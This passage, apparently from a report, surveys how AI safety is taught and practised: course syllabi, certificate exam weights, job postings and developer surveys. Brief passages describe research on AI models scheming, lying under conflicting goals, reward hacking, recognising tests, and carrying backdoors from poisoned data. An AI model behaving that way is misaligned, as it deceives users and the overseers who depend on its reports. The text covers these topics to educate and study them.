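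Labonne puts alignment in the track for people who train models and security in the engineer track, for people who build applications. A learner who takes only the engineer track therefore misses alignment. The division makes sense for technical skills, since application developers rarely run DPO. But they also need to know that a model can pursue the wrong goal, because that affects how much they let it do. ApX, a site that sells technical courses, separates the subjects further. Its course on alignment and safety covers RLHF, constitutional AI and red teaming at "specialist" level, and requires students to know deep learning and language models first.

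Microsoft's definition of safety is fairly broad but general. *Using Generative AI Responsibly*, a copy of lesson 3, has developers consider whether output is fair and "non-harmful", then covers principles of responsible AI and ways to apply them. Security has its own lesson, and in the accompanying video, *Securing Your Generative AI Applications*, Stegared-Pace covers common threats to AI systems and ways to protect them. The course therefore treats safety as more than protection against hostile users, but neither lesson's title or summary mentions a model whose goals differ from its developer's.

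DataTalks.Club's page uses "alignment" once, in the phrase "LLM judge alignment". Companies often have one language model grade another's answers, and the phrase means getting those grades to agree with people's. Across all seven lists of contents, "alignment" has three meanings, and only Frye's is close to what alignment researchers worry about.

The plans support the critics more strongly on how safety is defined than on where it is placed. About half cover safety late, but most treat it as preventing bad output, defending against attackers or both, regardless of where the unit comes.

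A list of contents may not show how much a course teaches about safety. One item in a one-hour video might last two minutes or ten, and a block of 11 topics on roadmap.sh might be 11 short notes that are quicker to read than one AlgoMaster chapter. A teacher can also use a lesson on agents to discuss what an agent shouldn't do, even if the title doesn't mention safety. Headings are more reliable evidence of what authors thought learners would look for than of what the course teaches.

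### What certificate exams count

Unlike most roadmaps, certificate exam outlines list a weight for each subject. Cloud and chip companies sell the best-known certificates and revise the exams regularly, so the figures here, which come from 2024 and 2025 outlines, may have changed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave safety the most weight in an exam for people who build generative AI products. Its professional certificate for generative AI developers, introduced in late 2025, covered five domains. The third, "AI Safety, Security, and Governance", made up 20% of the marks, nearly twice as much as testing and troubleshooting. The company's more basic AI Practitioner exam, launched in 2024, gave 14% to responsible AI and another 14% to security, compliance and governance. Those were the last two domains, but together they made up 28% of the exam.

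Other companies gave it less. Databricks, which sells data management software, allotted 8% of its exam for generative AI engineers to "Governance", or three or four of the 45 scored questions. This section, the fifth of six, covered protection against malicious users, the masking of sensitive data and the licensing of source material. NVIDIA's associate exam on language models gave 10% to "Trustworthy AI", including privacy, consent and bias. NVIDIA listed the exam topics alphabetically, so this topic's place at the end doesn't reflect its priority.

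Microsoft and Google Cloud included responsible AI in broader sections of their certification exams. The 2025 outline for Microsoft's Azure AI engineer exam put content filters and governance under planning and managing a solution, the first of six areas. That whole area was worth 20 to 25% of the exam. Google Cloud's exam for machine learning engineers covered responsible AI in the final section, with monitoring after deployment. Neither outline gave a separate weight for responsible AI.

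These weights are evidence against the idea that the industry treats safety as optional in training, but they are weaker evidence of candidates' competence in it. AWS, for example, requires a passing score only for the exam as a whole, so a candidate can do badly on the safety domain and still pass by doing well on the others.

The exams also define safety largely through controls that customers can buy or configure. AWS expects candidates to know its own filtering service, Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, and roadmap.sh similarly has a topic on OpenAI's moderation service. A company can reasonably test people on the tools they will use, and customers can't change how the underlying models learn. But the company has no commercial reason to ask whether a shop should let an assistant issue refunds, and none of these outlines made that kind of decision a separate domain.

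## Courses built around safety from the start

Some courses make safety their subject and treat machine learning as background. Several of them still teach how models work first, so they differ from general courses more in the dangers students learn to look for and the assignments they complete than in the order of topics.

### Accident models before algorithms

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a free online course called "Introduction to ML Safety", which Dan Hendrycks had spent eight months preparing. According to the Center's *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, most introductions to the field assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human existence. The Center wanted to reach machine learning researchers who might not be so open to it.

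The course's *Schedule*, from about early 2023, starts with an introduction and an optional review of deep learning, then covers safety engineering in lectures 3 to 5. Monitoring and attacks on models come next, followed by alignment in lectures 13 to 15 of 23, and the course ends with existential risk. Alignment comes no earlier than in some general courses, but by then students have learned ways of analysing accidents that they can apply to each later topic.

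Lecture 3 divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which *Summary of ML Safety Course* explains using flu. The hazard is the flu, exposure is how often someone meets possible carriers, and vulnerability is whatever makes the illness worse, such as old age. In the course's scheme, alignment reduces hazards, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability. For the shop's refund assistant, the hazard might be a tendency to approve doubtful claims, and exposure would be the number of claims it decides alone. The developer can't retrain the model, but she can reduce exposure by sending more claims to staff, even without knowing why the assistant approves bad ones.

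A learner objected in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that these categories overlap. He asked why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to real use wouldn't already be aligned. This is a fair criticism of the scheme as a theory, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants a list of places to look.

Lecture 4 includes the Swiss cheese model, which represents each protection as a slice of cheese with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) counts an organisation's safety culture as one of the slices, so a protection doesn't have to be software.

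Suppose an employee updating a shop's returns policy types 90 days instead of 30. A customer then asks for $240 back on a coat she bought ten weeks ago. The assistant reads the policy and agrees. The output filter finds nothing offensive in the reply. The payment software confirms that the order is hers and hasn't already been refunded, but requires a person's approval because the amount is above $100. A staff member checks the same policy page and approves the refund.

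All four layers worked as designed. The assistant and the employee relied on the same wrong page, and neither the filter nor the payment software checked the date. Someone using the model would ask what could make each layer fail and whether the same cause would make another layer fail. The developer could store the deadline separately in the payment software, so that one typing error no longer gets past every layer.

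Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model itself as an older model that assumes failures are random, and argues that risk depends on how the whole system is organised. The course's lecture on accident models already addressed part of this criticism by also covering complex systems and STAMP, a method that treats accidents as failures of control across an organisation, including its managers and rules.

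The Center defines alignment as reducing hazards from models "pursuing the wrong goals", which is close to what alignment researchers mean by it. Students write code to test a model's resistance to attack, detect unusual inputs and find hidden behaviour planted by poisoned data. They only answer written questions on safety engineering, although an AI engineer would probably use that part most.

### Repeating experiments at Harvard

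Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught a graduate course on AI safety in autumn 2025. Students applied by submitting "Homework Zero", which he set in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). They had to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. The application thus introduced students to a danger that arises in training, even without a hostile user.

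In *Call for suggestions*, Barak said he wanted to cover malfunction, misuse, bias, surveillance, misalignment and loss of control, among other dangers, and to learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety. The syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is nearly as broad, though its listed topics don't include aviation or drug safety. In week 2, students learned how companies train language models, and in week 3 they studied attacks and software security. Later sessions covered scheming and reward hacking, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses.

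Most weeks a group of students presented a small experiment. For the session on scheming, the planned experiment was to give models impossible tasks or conflicting objectives and see whether they lied. A product team could use the same test. For example, the shop's developer could tell her assistant to honour every valid claim but keep weekly refunds below a total too low to cover them, then check what it tells customers.

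For the midterm project, students reproduced one of five published results and added a variation of their own. The final project was a short research paper and a poster. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) collects these projects. One group studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait, such as a liking for owls, by training on seemingly unrelated text from that model, such as lists of numbers. The text contains no mentions of owls for a filter to remove.

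A few weeks into the term, Barak reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that the experiments were going better than he had feared, and that even failed ones were useful to present. Students' written comments on the readings showed him what they found confusing. But an exercise in writing rules for a model's behaviour ran over, so he had to postpone the material on catastrophic risks to mid-October. He also worried that the more philosophical lectures left students with too little practice. The head teaching assistant thought the structure had worked, but wanted final projects to start before November and students to get credit for the voluntary weekly experiments.

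In Harvard's student evaluation of the course (2025), 23 of the 35 students who gave an overall rating chose "excellent". Of the 32 who answered a question about their plans, 18 said the course had affected their future studies or job quite a bit or very much. Students' views of the risks changed to different degrees. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another took misalignment somewhat more seriously but still expected mostly "mundane but severe" harms, such as scams and job losses. The evaluation didn't test whether students had become better at finding hazards in a design.

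Barak's job at OpenAI is an obvious conflict of interest. He disclosed it in the syllabus and invited students to complain to the university if it bothered them. He also admitted that he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew its methods best. When a reader was surprised that outside speakers were harder to get, he listed seven from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three research organisations who had already agreed to come.

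That is a reasonable answer to the worry that students would hear only OpenAI's view. It doesn't fully answer a student who complained in the evaluation that the course took the industry's safety work "as gospel", because four of the seven speakers still came from the industry, working for OpenAI's competitors. The same student wanted more time to challenge guests and thought putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Most classmates seem to have felt freer, as 27 of 29 agreed they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics.

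The course ran again in autumn 2026 with more outside speakers on some subjects. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025. According to Barak's blog, Windows on Theory (2026), the academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones taught that session in 2026.

### Capabilities first in Japan

In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) surveyed nine safety and ethics offerings, three of them in Japan, before describing their own course. The university courses outside Japan typically combined the basics of AI models with safety concepts and practice in evaluation. The Japanese offerings concentrated on ethics and general literacy, and none had much structured technical practice. The researchers chose the nine as illustrations, so the survey can't show what is typical. Its ratings are also rough; for example, the text describes a Princeton seminar as including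 coding projects that replicate safety papers, but the table rates its technical practice as "limited".

Their course was a graduate elective at a private science and engineering university, with 35 students in 2024. It met once a week for seven weeks, for three and a half hours each time, and involved no programming. One of its stated principles was "Capabilities first, safety second", which sounds like the order critics object to. The first two weeks covered machine learning and generative models. Alignment began in week 3 and took up much of the remaining time, with sessions on oversight, interpretability and governance.

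Technical knowledge alone wasn't enough to pass the course. Attendance earned 20% of the marks. The other 80% came from a group presentation on a specific failure, such as a false answer or a badly chosen reward, and a final project on risk. For the project, groups had to say who might be harmed, how they would test for the harm, what would count as success and how they would reduce the risk. A team building the refund assistant could use the same outline for its own threat model. Unlike courses that teach safety in the final week, this one left enough time to practise and grade it, even though it taught safety second.

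In a survey at the end of the course, 16 of the 19 students who replied said they had at least somewhat achieved its aim in ethics and safety reasoning. Two said they had not achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues conclude that the sequence was effective, but the survey can't establish this because nobody took the course in a different order, there was no test beforehand, and the students rated themselves. Another 16 students didn't reply, and they may have been less satisfied. Several students asked for practical demonstrations, and the instructors plan to add short ones, such as a prompt injection attack.

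In *Safety in Generative AI* at the University of California, San Diego, Yu-Xiang Wang (2025) also planned to teach generative models before risks. By contrast, a 2024 safety course at Stanford University opened with the question of what safe AI means and made its machine learning review optional. Harvard could start with safety partly because it required applicants to know machine learning already. Safety courses still require technical knowledge, but some expect students to have it before they enrol.

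### What counts as a threat

*AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of the MIT student group MAIA, separates alignment problems most clearly. The third of its nine units covers outer alignment, which concerns whether the goal that developers set in training matches what they want. The fourth covers inner alignment, or whether the model learns that goal. Governance and careers come later.

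Frye's proxy problem is a failure of outer alignment, as when a company rewards a refund assistant for every ticket it closes. If the company instead rewards only correct decisions, but customers with valid claims nearly always wrote long messages in the training examples, the assistant may learn to refund people who write long messages. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was right but the model learned a pattern that happened to accompany it. A better reward would fix the first assistant, while fixing the second would require more varied examples and tests in which short messages contain valid claims.

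MAIA teaches RLHF in its unit on outer alignment, alongside the ways a stated goal can differ from the intended one. Labonne's course for people who train models presents similar methods as ways to improve a model's tone and accuracy, so a student could learn the same algorithm in both courses but come away with different concerns about it.

The group also has a unit called "Threat Models" on power-seeking AI, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and the gradual loss of human influence. Product-oriented plans such as roadmap.sh's mostly cover hostile users, leaked data and offensive replies. Prompt injection is one of the few topics that Harvard's course shares with them. The safety courses are much better at covering dangers that start in training, including models that behave well only when they recognise a test. The spring version of MAIA's curriculum listed general evaluations and alignment audits,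 and the summer version added "evaluation awareness".

But a course that defines safety broadly may not give students practice on the kind of system they will build. A student can finish MAIA's reading list without studying a wrongly refused refund or a badly set permission. The Center's accident models, and the risk plans that students wrote in Japan, apply more directly to ordinary products.

### Who takes these courses

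The effects of these courses are hard to judge because students choose to take them. About 270 people filled in the interest form for Harvard's course and 65 enrolled, after a homework assignment that would have put off anyone with only a mild interest. One student who introduces himself in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* already helped run Harvard's AI safety student group. If such students later write better threat models, they might have done so without the course.

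Another objection is that a separate safety course can lead people who don't take it to see safety as a job for specialists. The Center wrote its course for people interested in research, and MAIA's course ends by covering careers in safety. An engineer who takes neither may reasonably conclude that other people are handling the problem, much as Widder and Nafus's participants did.

Carnegie Mellon's course on machine learning in production takes a more integrated approach to safety. Lecture 23 presents safety as a property of whole systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. It treats practical alignment as a question of requirements, namely whether the model's goal matches the product's and the product's goal matches its users'. An app that maximises engagement to sell advertisements may fail its users even though the model does what the company asked. The lecture comes late in the course, but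 its slides refer students back to earlier lectures on requirements and architecture, which connects safety to design decisions. A chapter in the course's textbook covers how to build a safe system from unreliable parts, and counts stress and financial loss as harms alongside physical injury.

This approach reaches engineers who would never sign up for a course on AI safety, but a lecture or two can't go far into why a model might deceive its testers. A sensible division would have everyone who builds AI products practise hazard analysis on them, which needs no advanced mathematics, while specialists take a separate course on subliminal learning and interpretability.

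## What job descriptions ask of AI engineers

Employers hiring people to build AI products rarely mention "AI safety" or "responsible AI" in job postings. They more often ask for guardrails, evaluation, access control and logging, and usually give reliability or security as the reason. Counting safety terms in job postings therefore misses a fair amount of safety work, though most of that work is narrow.

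### How often employers use the words

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published the broadest count in June 2025. It searched job postings that mentioned AI in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, 0.9% of a country's AI-related postings contained one of these phrases, up from almost none in 2019. The share was 1.7% in the Netherlands, 1.2% in the UK and 1% in the US.

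In the US, AI-related postings for technology jobs used responsible AI terms less often than those in several other fields. The terms appeared in 3.5% of AI-related postings for legal jobs and 2.3% of those in banking and finance. Indeed suggests this is because people in these fields have to use AI in ways that comply with existing laws. But Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*, a trade report on the same data, gives higher figures for arts and entertainment (4.5%) and architecture (4.1%), so compliance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

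The 0.9% is a share of "AI-related" postings, which include any that mention AI, so it doesn't measure how many AI engineering jobs involve safety. In a separate analysis of US postings from July 2024 to June 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab found that 52% of those mentioning AI were about building AI tools or using models directly. About 14% were about AI in recruitment. For example, a restaurant looking for cooks might send applicants to an AI-driven hiring platform, but it has little reason to mention AI safety. In roughly a quarter of the postings, it was unclear what AI had to do with the job.

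Indeed does not appear to have updated its responsible AI count since. In January 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that, by its measure, 4.2% of US postings mentioned AI in December 2025. If about 1% of those still included responsible AI terms, that would be about one in 2,400 US postings.

### What AI engineer postings ask for

Three analyses looked only at postings for AI engineers. For *What 1,000+ Job Descriptions Reveal About the AI Engineer Role in 2026*, Alexey Grigorev collected postings in Berlin, Amsterdam, London, Los Angeles and New York from a technology job site. He had a language model sort 889 of them by type, and about 70% were jobs working directly on language model systems. For *AI Engineer Job Outlook 2026*, Magnet (2026) searched 903 US postings from the job site Glassdoor for keywords. Grigorev sells a course on AI engineering and Magnet writes for an online school,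 so both have an interest in telling readers which skills to learn. The smallest analysis, *So You Want to Be an AI Engineer?* by the venture capital firm Heavybit, covers 31 postings at 21 companies.

The table gives the percentage of postings that mentioned each skill.

| Skill | Grigorev, 889 postings | Magnet, 903 postings | Heavybit, 31 postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 35.9% | 13.6% | 29% |
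| Agents | 14.4% | 10.6% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning | 8.5% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Evaluation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 61% |
| AI ethics | Not listed | 2.2% | Not listed |
| AI safety and security | Not listed | 1.2% | Not listed |

Evaluation is mentioned in 61% of Heavybit's 31 postings but only about 5% of postings in the larger samples. Heavybit's sample is far too small to represent the market, but chance alone doesn't explain the gap, because the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way if the postings had been picked at random. Heavybit, Grigorev and Magnet probably counted different things. Grigorev lists evaluation as a machine learning skill, next to model training, and Magnet counts "model evaluation", while Heavybit seems to have counted any mention of evals. Grigorev also defines an AI engineer as someone who "owns the design, evaluation, and production operation" of these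 systems, which would be odd if only one employer in 22 wanted evaluation.

Magnet is the only one of the three to give figures for ethics and safety. Out of 903 postings, about 20 mention AI ethics and 11 mention AI safety and security. Her examples of safety and security are resisting attacks, deploying securely and preventing misuse. All three examples concern hostile people, as do most of the safety topics in the roadmap.sh plan.

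Grigorev's summary of the daily work is more informative than his percentages. He lists evaluation and guardrails among the core duties, as ways of ensuring quality, and security and compliance as secondary duties that only some jobs include. This counts against the claim that employers treat guardrails as optional, but it also suggests that they see guardrails mainly as a way to make the product work well. For the shop's refund assistant, improving quality often protects customers too. A check that stops it inventing a returns policy does both. The two aims differ when the assistant does something that benefits the shop but harms the customer, such as talking her out of a valid claim.

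The skill list in Grigorev's article has no entry for safety, guardrails, red teaming or alignment, so it doesn't show how often employers use those words. His open dataset would be a good place to count them. It has since grown to 1,765 job descriptions and more than 5,600 separate duties, according to SourcePulse's *ai-engineering-field-guide*.

Searching by job title also returns postings for other kinds of work. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a program to recognise AI development jobs from their duties as well as their titles, and ran it on US postings from 2010 to early 2026. It classified 94% of machine learning engineer postings as AI development jobs, but only 66% of postings for general AI engineers. They mention a generative AI engineer whose main task was to teach clients about AI development. Title searches also miss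 some of the most relevant employers. Heavybit found that OpenAI and Anthropic do not advertise for "AI engineers", although both hire people to build applications on their models.

### The older data and machine learning jobs

*Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) compares job postings for prompt engineers with those for more established jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries on a single day in April 2025. Most were for data analysts, data engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers, and 72 were for prompt engineers. They report 20,662 postings after removing duplicates, though their figures for each job add up to 22,608. A language model extracted the skills from each posting, and software then sorted the technical skills into 12 groups.

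None of the 12 groups is about safety, ethics or testing for harm. In the four established jobs, the closest of the most common skills is data governance, with 1,012 mentions, compared with 11,247 for the database language SQL. The method is bad at detecting rare skills because the researchers named each group after its five most frequent entries. If 1% of employers had asked for red teaming, it would have been included in a larger group whose name didn't mention it. The study is good evidence that safety was not a standard requirement in these jobs, but it can't show how many employers asked for it.

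The researchers left out AI engineers because employers use that title for several different jobs. They cite a study of 367 Dutch job advertisements from 2018 to 2021 in which some "AI engineers" mainly built models, others mainly wrote software, and others did both.

### What employers mean by it

Individual postings show more clearly what employers want protection from. ShipBob, a logistics company, wants an engineer who can build "robust guardrails, evaluation frameworks, and logging systems" so that its AI agents "perform predictably". Its posting, *Applied AI Engineer Agentic Systems*, lists the stages of the work as discovery, agent architecture, prompt engineering or fine-tuning, hardening, and deployment. Hardening, which means making a system more resistant to failure and attack, comes after the design, much as critics would expect. But the engineer also works with the logistics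 and support teams to find tasks for agents, and can therefore say that an agent shouldn't do a particular task, which is a more basic safety decision than any guardrail.

Rice Business' *Job Description* is for a junior AI engineer who works under more senior colleagues. The duties include helping to evaluate a model's outputs for "quality, accuracy, factuality, and bias" and documenting how models behave. The description lists bias alongside factual accuracy, as another property of the outputs to test.

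An employer advertising on the job site WeAreDevelopers comes closest to the add-on framing. Under "LLM Guardrails & Responsible AI", the advertisement lists installing guardrail software against prompt injection, hallucinations and unsafe output. This reduces responsible AI to three problems that a filter might catch. The advertisement also lists strict data access controls under "Security & Governance" and incident response under operations. Both would probably do more for the refund assistant's customers than the guardrail software.

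Another employer on hotfix.jobs describes "Responsible AI Controls & Operations" quite differently. The engineer implements access management, output validation and audit logging, and helps to test, monitor and roll back releases. She also supplies evidence for security, privacy and governance reviews and reports risks to technical leads, but other people appear to make the main decisions. Many of Widder and Nafus's participants also thought harm was somebody else's concern, though this employer at least makes reporting it part of the job.

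In OpenAI's advertisements for engineers to build developer safeguards and anti-abuse systems, "safety" means protecting people from what thousands of different customers might do with its models. This is work on a different scale from ShipBob's, which is to protect its own operations from what its agents might do. A model that learned the wrong goal could hurt either company, but neither kind of advertisement makes this a central concern, and OpenAI employs alignment researchers to work on it.

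Hiring templates may influence what employers mean by AI safety, since some employers presumably copy from them. daily.dev's hiring guide, *AI Safety Engineer*, lists content filters, output monitoring and input checks as core work. It also puts RLHF and constitutional AI under "Guardrails implementation", although both are training methods that change the model itself. A recruiter who relied on it could reasonably think that all safety work consists of adding guardrails. Another template with the same title is broader, including tools for studying a model's internals and safeguards against "unintended, harmful, or deceptive" behaviour. These templates don't show how many employers want any of this work.

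### Specialists and other professions

Employers were hiring responsible AI specialists before ChatGPT. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. The largest group, 24 postings, was for technical researchers on topics such as fairness, safety, alignment and privacy. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy or social science, and only eight were for engineers.

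Those eight engineering jobs were more ambitious than most of the current duties quoted above. Employers wanted engineers to build company-wide tools to test for bias, safety and alignment, and to help establish a safety culture. They also wanted people who knew how to manage safety throughout a system's life. Few put much weight on communication skills, which seems strange for a job meant to change a company's culture.

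Rismani and Moon interviewed no engineers, so their account of these jobs is based only on the advertisements. They searched for terms such as "AI ethics" and "fairness" but not for "safety" or "alignment", so they probably missed some safety jobs. Their material was all in English and came from North America and Europe.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) uses a larger and more recent collection, covering three years of postings from the AI safety and security section of a job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Of these, 645 were at six AI laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The board's staff tagged 48.7% of the laboratory jobs with information security, 39.2% with software engineering and 37.1% with research. Many jobs had more than one tag. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models,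 research was the most common tag, at 54.4%.

These figures don't show how laboratories divide their whole workforce, because 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list and tags only the main skills. The board also explicitly covers security, which raises security's share. The figures are still evidence against the idea that safety jobs at laboratories are mostly alignment research. Under Khlaaf's definitions, a large part of this work would count as security.

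Ordinary companies also give some of this work to people who aren't engineers. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 US postings for privacy jobs and found AI-related language in 51% of them, spread across compliance, legal and governance work. Corvi, a careers site that searched 528,697 postings in 2026, quotes a financial employer that wants someone to challenge its uses of AI and assess "output risk, and customer impact". Corvi also reports that product designers plan how AI systems ask for approval and hand over to people.

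At a large retailer, a designer might decide when the AI refund assistant passes a customer to staff, a security specialist might check which tools it can use, and a privacy officer might decide which records it can read. The AI engineer's job description could omit these tasks because colleagues handle them or because nobody has thought of them, and a reader could not tell which from the posting.

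### Why word counts mislead

Counting safety words misses work that employers describe in other terms. Corvi quotes a security job posting whose duties include assessing "prompt injection, tool data-exfiltration, over-broad tool access". The quoted duty doesn't contain the word "safety", but over-broad tool access would let a refund assistant pay out $500 without approval.

Safety jobs can also have titles that don't mention safety. In July 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for a "Senior Prompt Engineer" at a salary of up to £135,000. Vu and Oppenlaender describe the job as drawing out what advanced AI systems can do and improving the software that lets them act as agents. A product company could use the same words for a job unrelated to safety, but this job was on the institute's evaluations team.

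*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how often employers ask for collaboration and communication without using those words, for example by asking for someone who can explain solutions to non-technical partners. Two people and a language model read 500 machine learning postings and 500 software engineering postings. About one in five requirements for collaboration and one in four for communication were only implicit. A keyword search would also miss implicit requirements for safety, though the proportion could be higher or lower.

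Counts of postings that mention responsible AI can also overstate how many jobs involve it. If a company describes itself as committed to responsible AI in every advertisement, the count includes its postings for unrelated jobs, such as accounting. Indeed found no clear link between the strength of a country's AI regulation and how often employers there mentioned responsible AI, and Onrec puts the correlation at a weak 0.21. Indeed suggests that some companies use the language to build their reputation, and notes that multinationals often publish much the same posting in several countries.

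A keyword search of job postings can count words that are used in a different sense. Magnet reports that more than a quarter of AI engineer postings mention degrees in architecture, and suggests that employers value the field because it is analytical and practical. The employers were much more likely asking for experience with software or cloud architecture. A search for "safety" or "alignment" can make the same error, since a posting may mean workplace safety or alignment between teams.

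Researchers could avoid many of these errors by reading the duties, as Azamnouri and colleagues did, but they would still have to decide which duties count as safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would include access control when its purpose is to prevent harm from an AI system, while Khlaaf would class much of it as security. Two careful teams could therefore read the same postings and report very different amounts of safety work.

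Even a perfect count would show only what employers say they want when they hire. Employers may copy an old advertisement, ask for more than they expect to get, or leave out routine work that any applicant would take for granted. ShipBob's advertisement doesn't show whether its new engineer will spend half of each week on guardrails or get to them only after an agent has made an expensive mistake. Surveys and interviews are better evidence of what engineers check once they have the job.

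## What practitioners say they fear, check and control

AI developers say they worry about a fairly wide range of dangers, including problems in a model's training data. They report checking for fewer of these dangers, and say they seldom check before choosing a model. Most studies of working developers did not cover alignment researchers' main concern, models that pursue the wrong goals, so developers' views on it are much less clear.

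### What developers mean by safety

The most detailed evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied developers building software on pretrained models. They analysed interviews with 16 people, most of whom they found through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They then surveyed 86 developers and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

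The interviewers asked a broad question about AI safety and let participants interpret it. One participant talked about preventing a model from giving answers that were offensive or against local laws. Another listed jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), stolen data, racist replies, hallucinations, and serious bugs in code copied from a model. A third mentioned privacy and whether documents supported the model's answers.

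This meaning of safety is broader than content moderation because it includes ordinary mistakes. If the shop's refund assistant invented a returns policy, these developers would probably call it a safety problem. In the AI engineer postings that mention safety, the word mostly refers to attacks and misuse.

When participants brought up subjects such as superintelligence or carbon emissions, the interviewers steered them back to concrete technical failures, so the interviews can't show that developers ignore loss of control. The survey covered only concerns from the interviews, so its respondents couldn't rate loss of control.

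### Which dangers worry them most

The table shows how many interviewees raised each concern, how many survey respondents rated it "very" or "extremely" important, and how many incidents involved it. One incident can involve several concerns.

| Concern | Interviewees, out of 16 | Rated very or extremely important | Share of 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 97% | 7.6% |
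| Content of pretraining data | 5 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 8 | 87% | 2.1% |
| Reliability and robustness | 8 | 87% | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 87% | 27.7% |
| Safe storage and handling of data | 4 | 84% | 3.1% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 81% | 30.9% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 78% | 32.4% |

Nearly all survey respondents considered the training data important, and bad output ranked last. These ratings count against the claim that engineers see safety as a filter on a finished model. Interviewees said that biased or private material in the data could affect how the model behaves, and some mentioned backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through training. One also said he couldn't simply use somebody's photo to train an image generator, a concern about the person in the photo, whatever the model later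 produces.

But respondents can easily tell a researcher that something is very important, and more than three quarters did so for every item. The result for fine-tuning data also may not apply to the developer of the refund assistant, because she doesn't fine-tune her model.

Harmful output came up most often in the interviews but had the lowest share of high ratings in the survey. One likely reason is that the two groups were different people. Another is that survey respondents were given a list, and people can recognise dangers on a list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. An engineer starting a new design usually has no such list, so the interviews may be a better guide to what she would put in a threat model.

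Half of the incidents involved unreliable models, such as self-driving software that ran red lights. Almost a third involved irresponsible or unintended use, such as when a company's automated system dismissed employees without human review. Survey respondents gave this kind of use the lowest average score of the eight concerns, 4.21 out of 5. About 15% of incidents combined the two problems, with people relying on an unreliable system for something it wasn't meant to do.

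Developers may be right to worry about data as much as they do, despite the low incident figures. The database draws on news coverage, and a journalist can report that a chatbot insulted a customer without knowing what was in its training data.

### When they check

Gao and colleagues asked 16 interviewees what they did at each stage of development. Few described much work before choosing a model. Five looked up information about a model's robustness or ethical problems, three examined the contents of datasets, and three worked out who would use the product and what would be sensitive for them. Half relied on companies to have taken precautions. One participant said people choose Meta's models because "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

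They did much more during development. Fourteen tested for failures, and 11 reworked the model or its prompts when they found some. The quality of testing varied a lot. One participant picked some questions at random and read the answers, while another scored answers automatically and sent the worst to people for review. Seven filtered inputs or outputs.

After release, seven monitored the model's inputs and outputs, and nine collected feedback from users. Collecting feedback was the least common practice covered in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Some open-source developers released their software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback again.

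So these developers did most of their safety work in the middle of a project, which is earlier than the critics suggest but too late to influence the choice of model. The shop's developer could give two candidate models the same 50 questions about returns and see which one invents fewer rules. Once she has written her prompts and tests around one model, switching takes much more work.

The contrast between high awareness and weak early checks is less certain than it looks. The survey included only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, so it didn't cover reading about a model or examining its data before adopting it. The evidence of weak checks therefore comes from the 16 interviewees, some of whom may have done checks they didn't mention. The 96% who considered pretraining data important were a different group.

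A much larger survey suggests that safety isn't prominent when engineers choose models. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) asked respondents for their three main considerations in choosing a model for production. Accuracy came first at 67%, followed by cost and abilities such as tool use, at 53% each. A third of respondents chose privacy and data controls. The published list of answers has no option for safety, and only 1% chose "other".

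### What they monitor and control

Yaron is a partner at Amplify Partners, an investment firm that ran the survey with the software companies Notion and Vercel. The 1,048 respondents chose to take part, and about 68% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Founders and chief technology officers made up 23% of the sample and AI engineers 19%. The results may not hold for the industry as a whole.

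Only 15% of respondents said they monitored safety or policy violations in production, compared with 56% who monitored quality and 48% who monitored cost. The same share used red teaming, while 61% relied on manual review or "vibe checks", in which somebody reads some outputs and judges whether they seem good.

These figures may understate how much monitoring goes on. The answers add up to about 247%, so respondents gave about two and a half each on average. Only 13% named latency, the time a system takes to respond, although most companies that run software monitor it. Many respondents probably named only the things they cared about most. If so, the 15% is the share that treats safety violations as a priority. Another 37% monitored hallucinations or other incorrect output, which Gao and colleagues' participants would have counted as safety.

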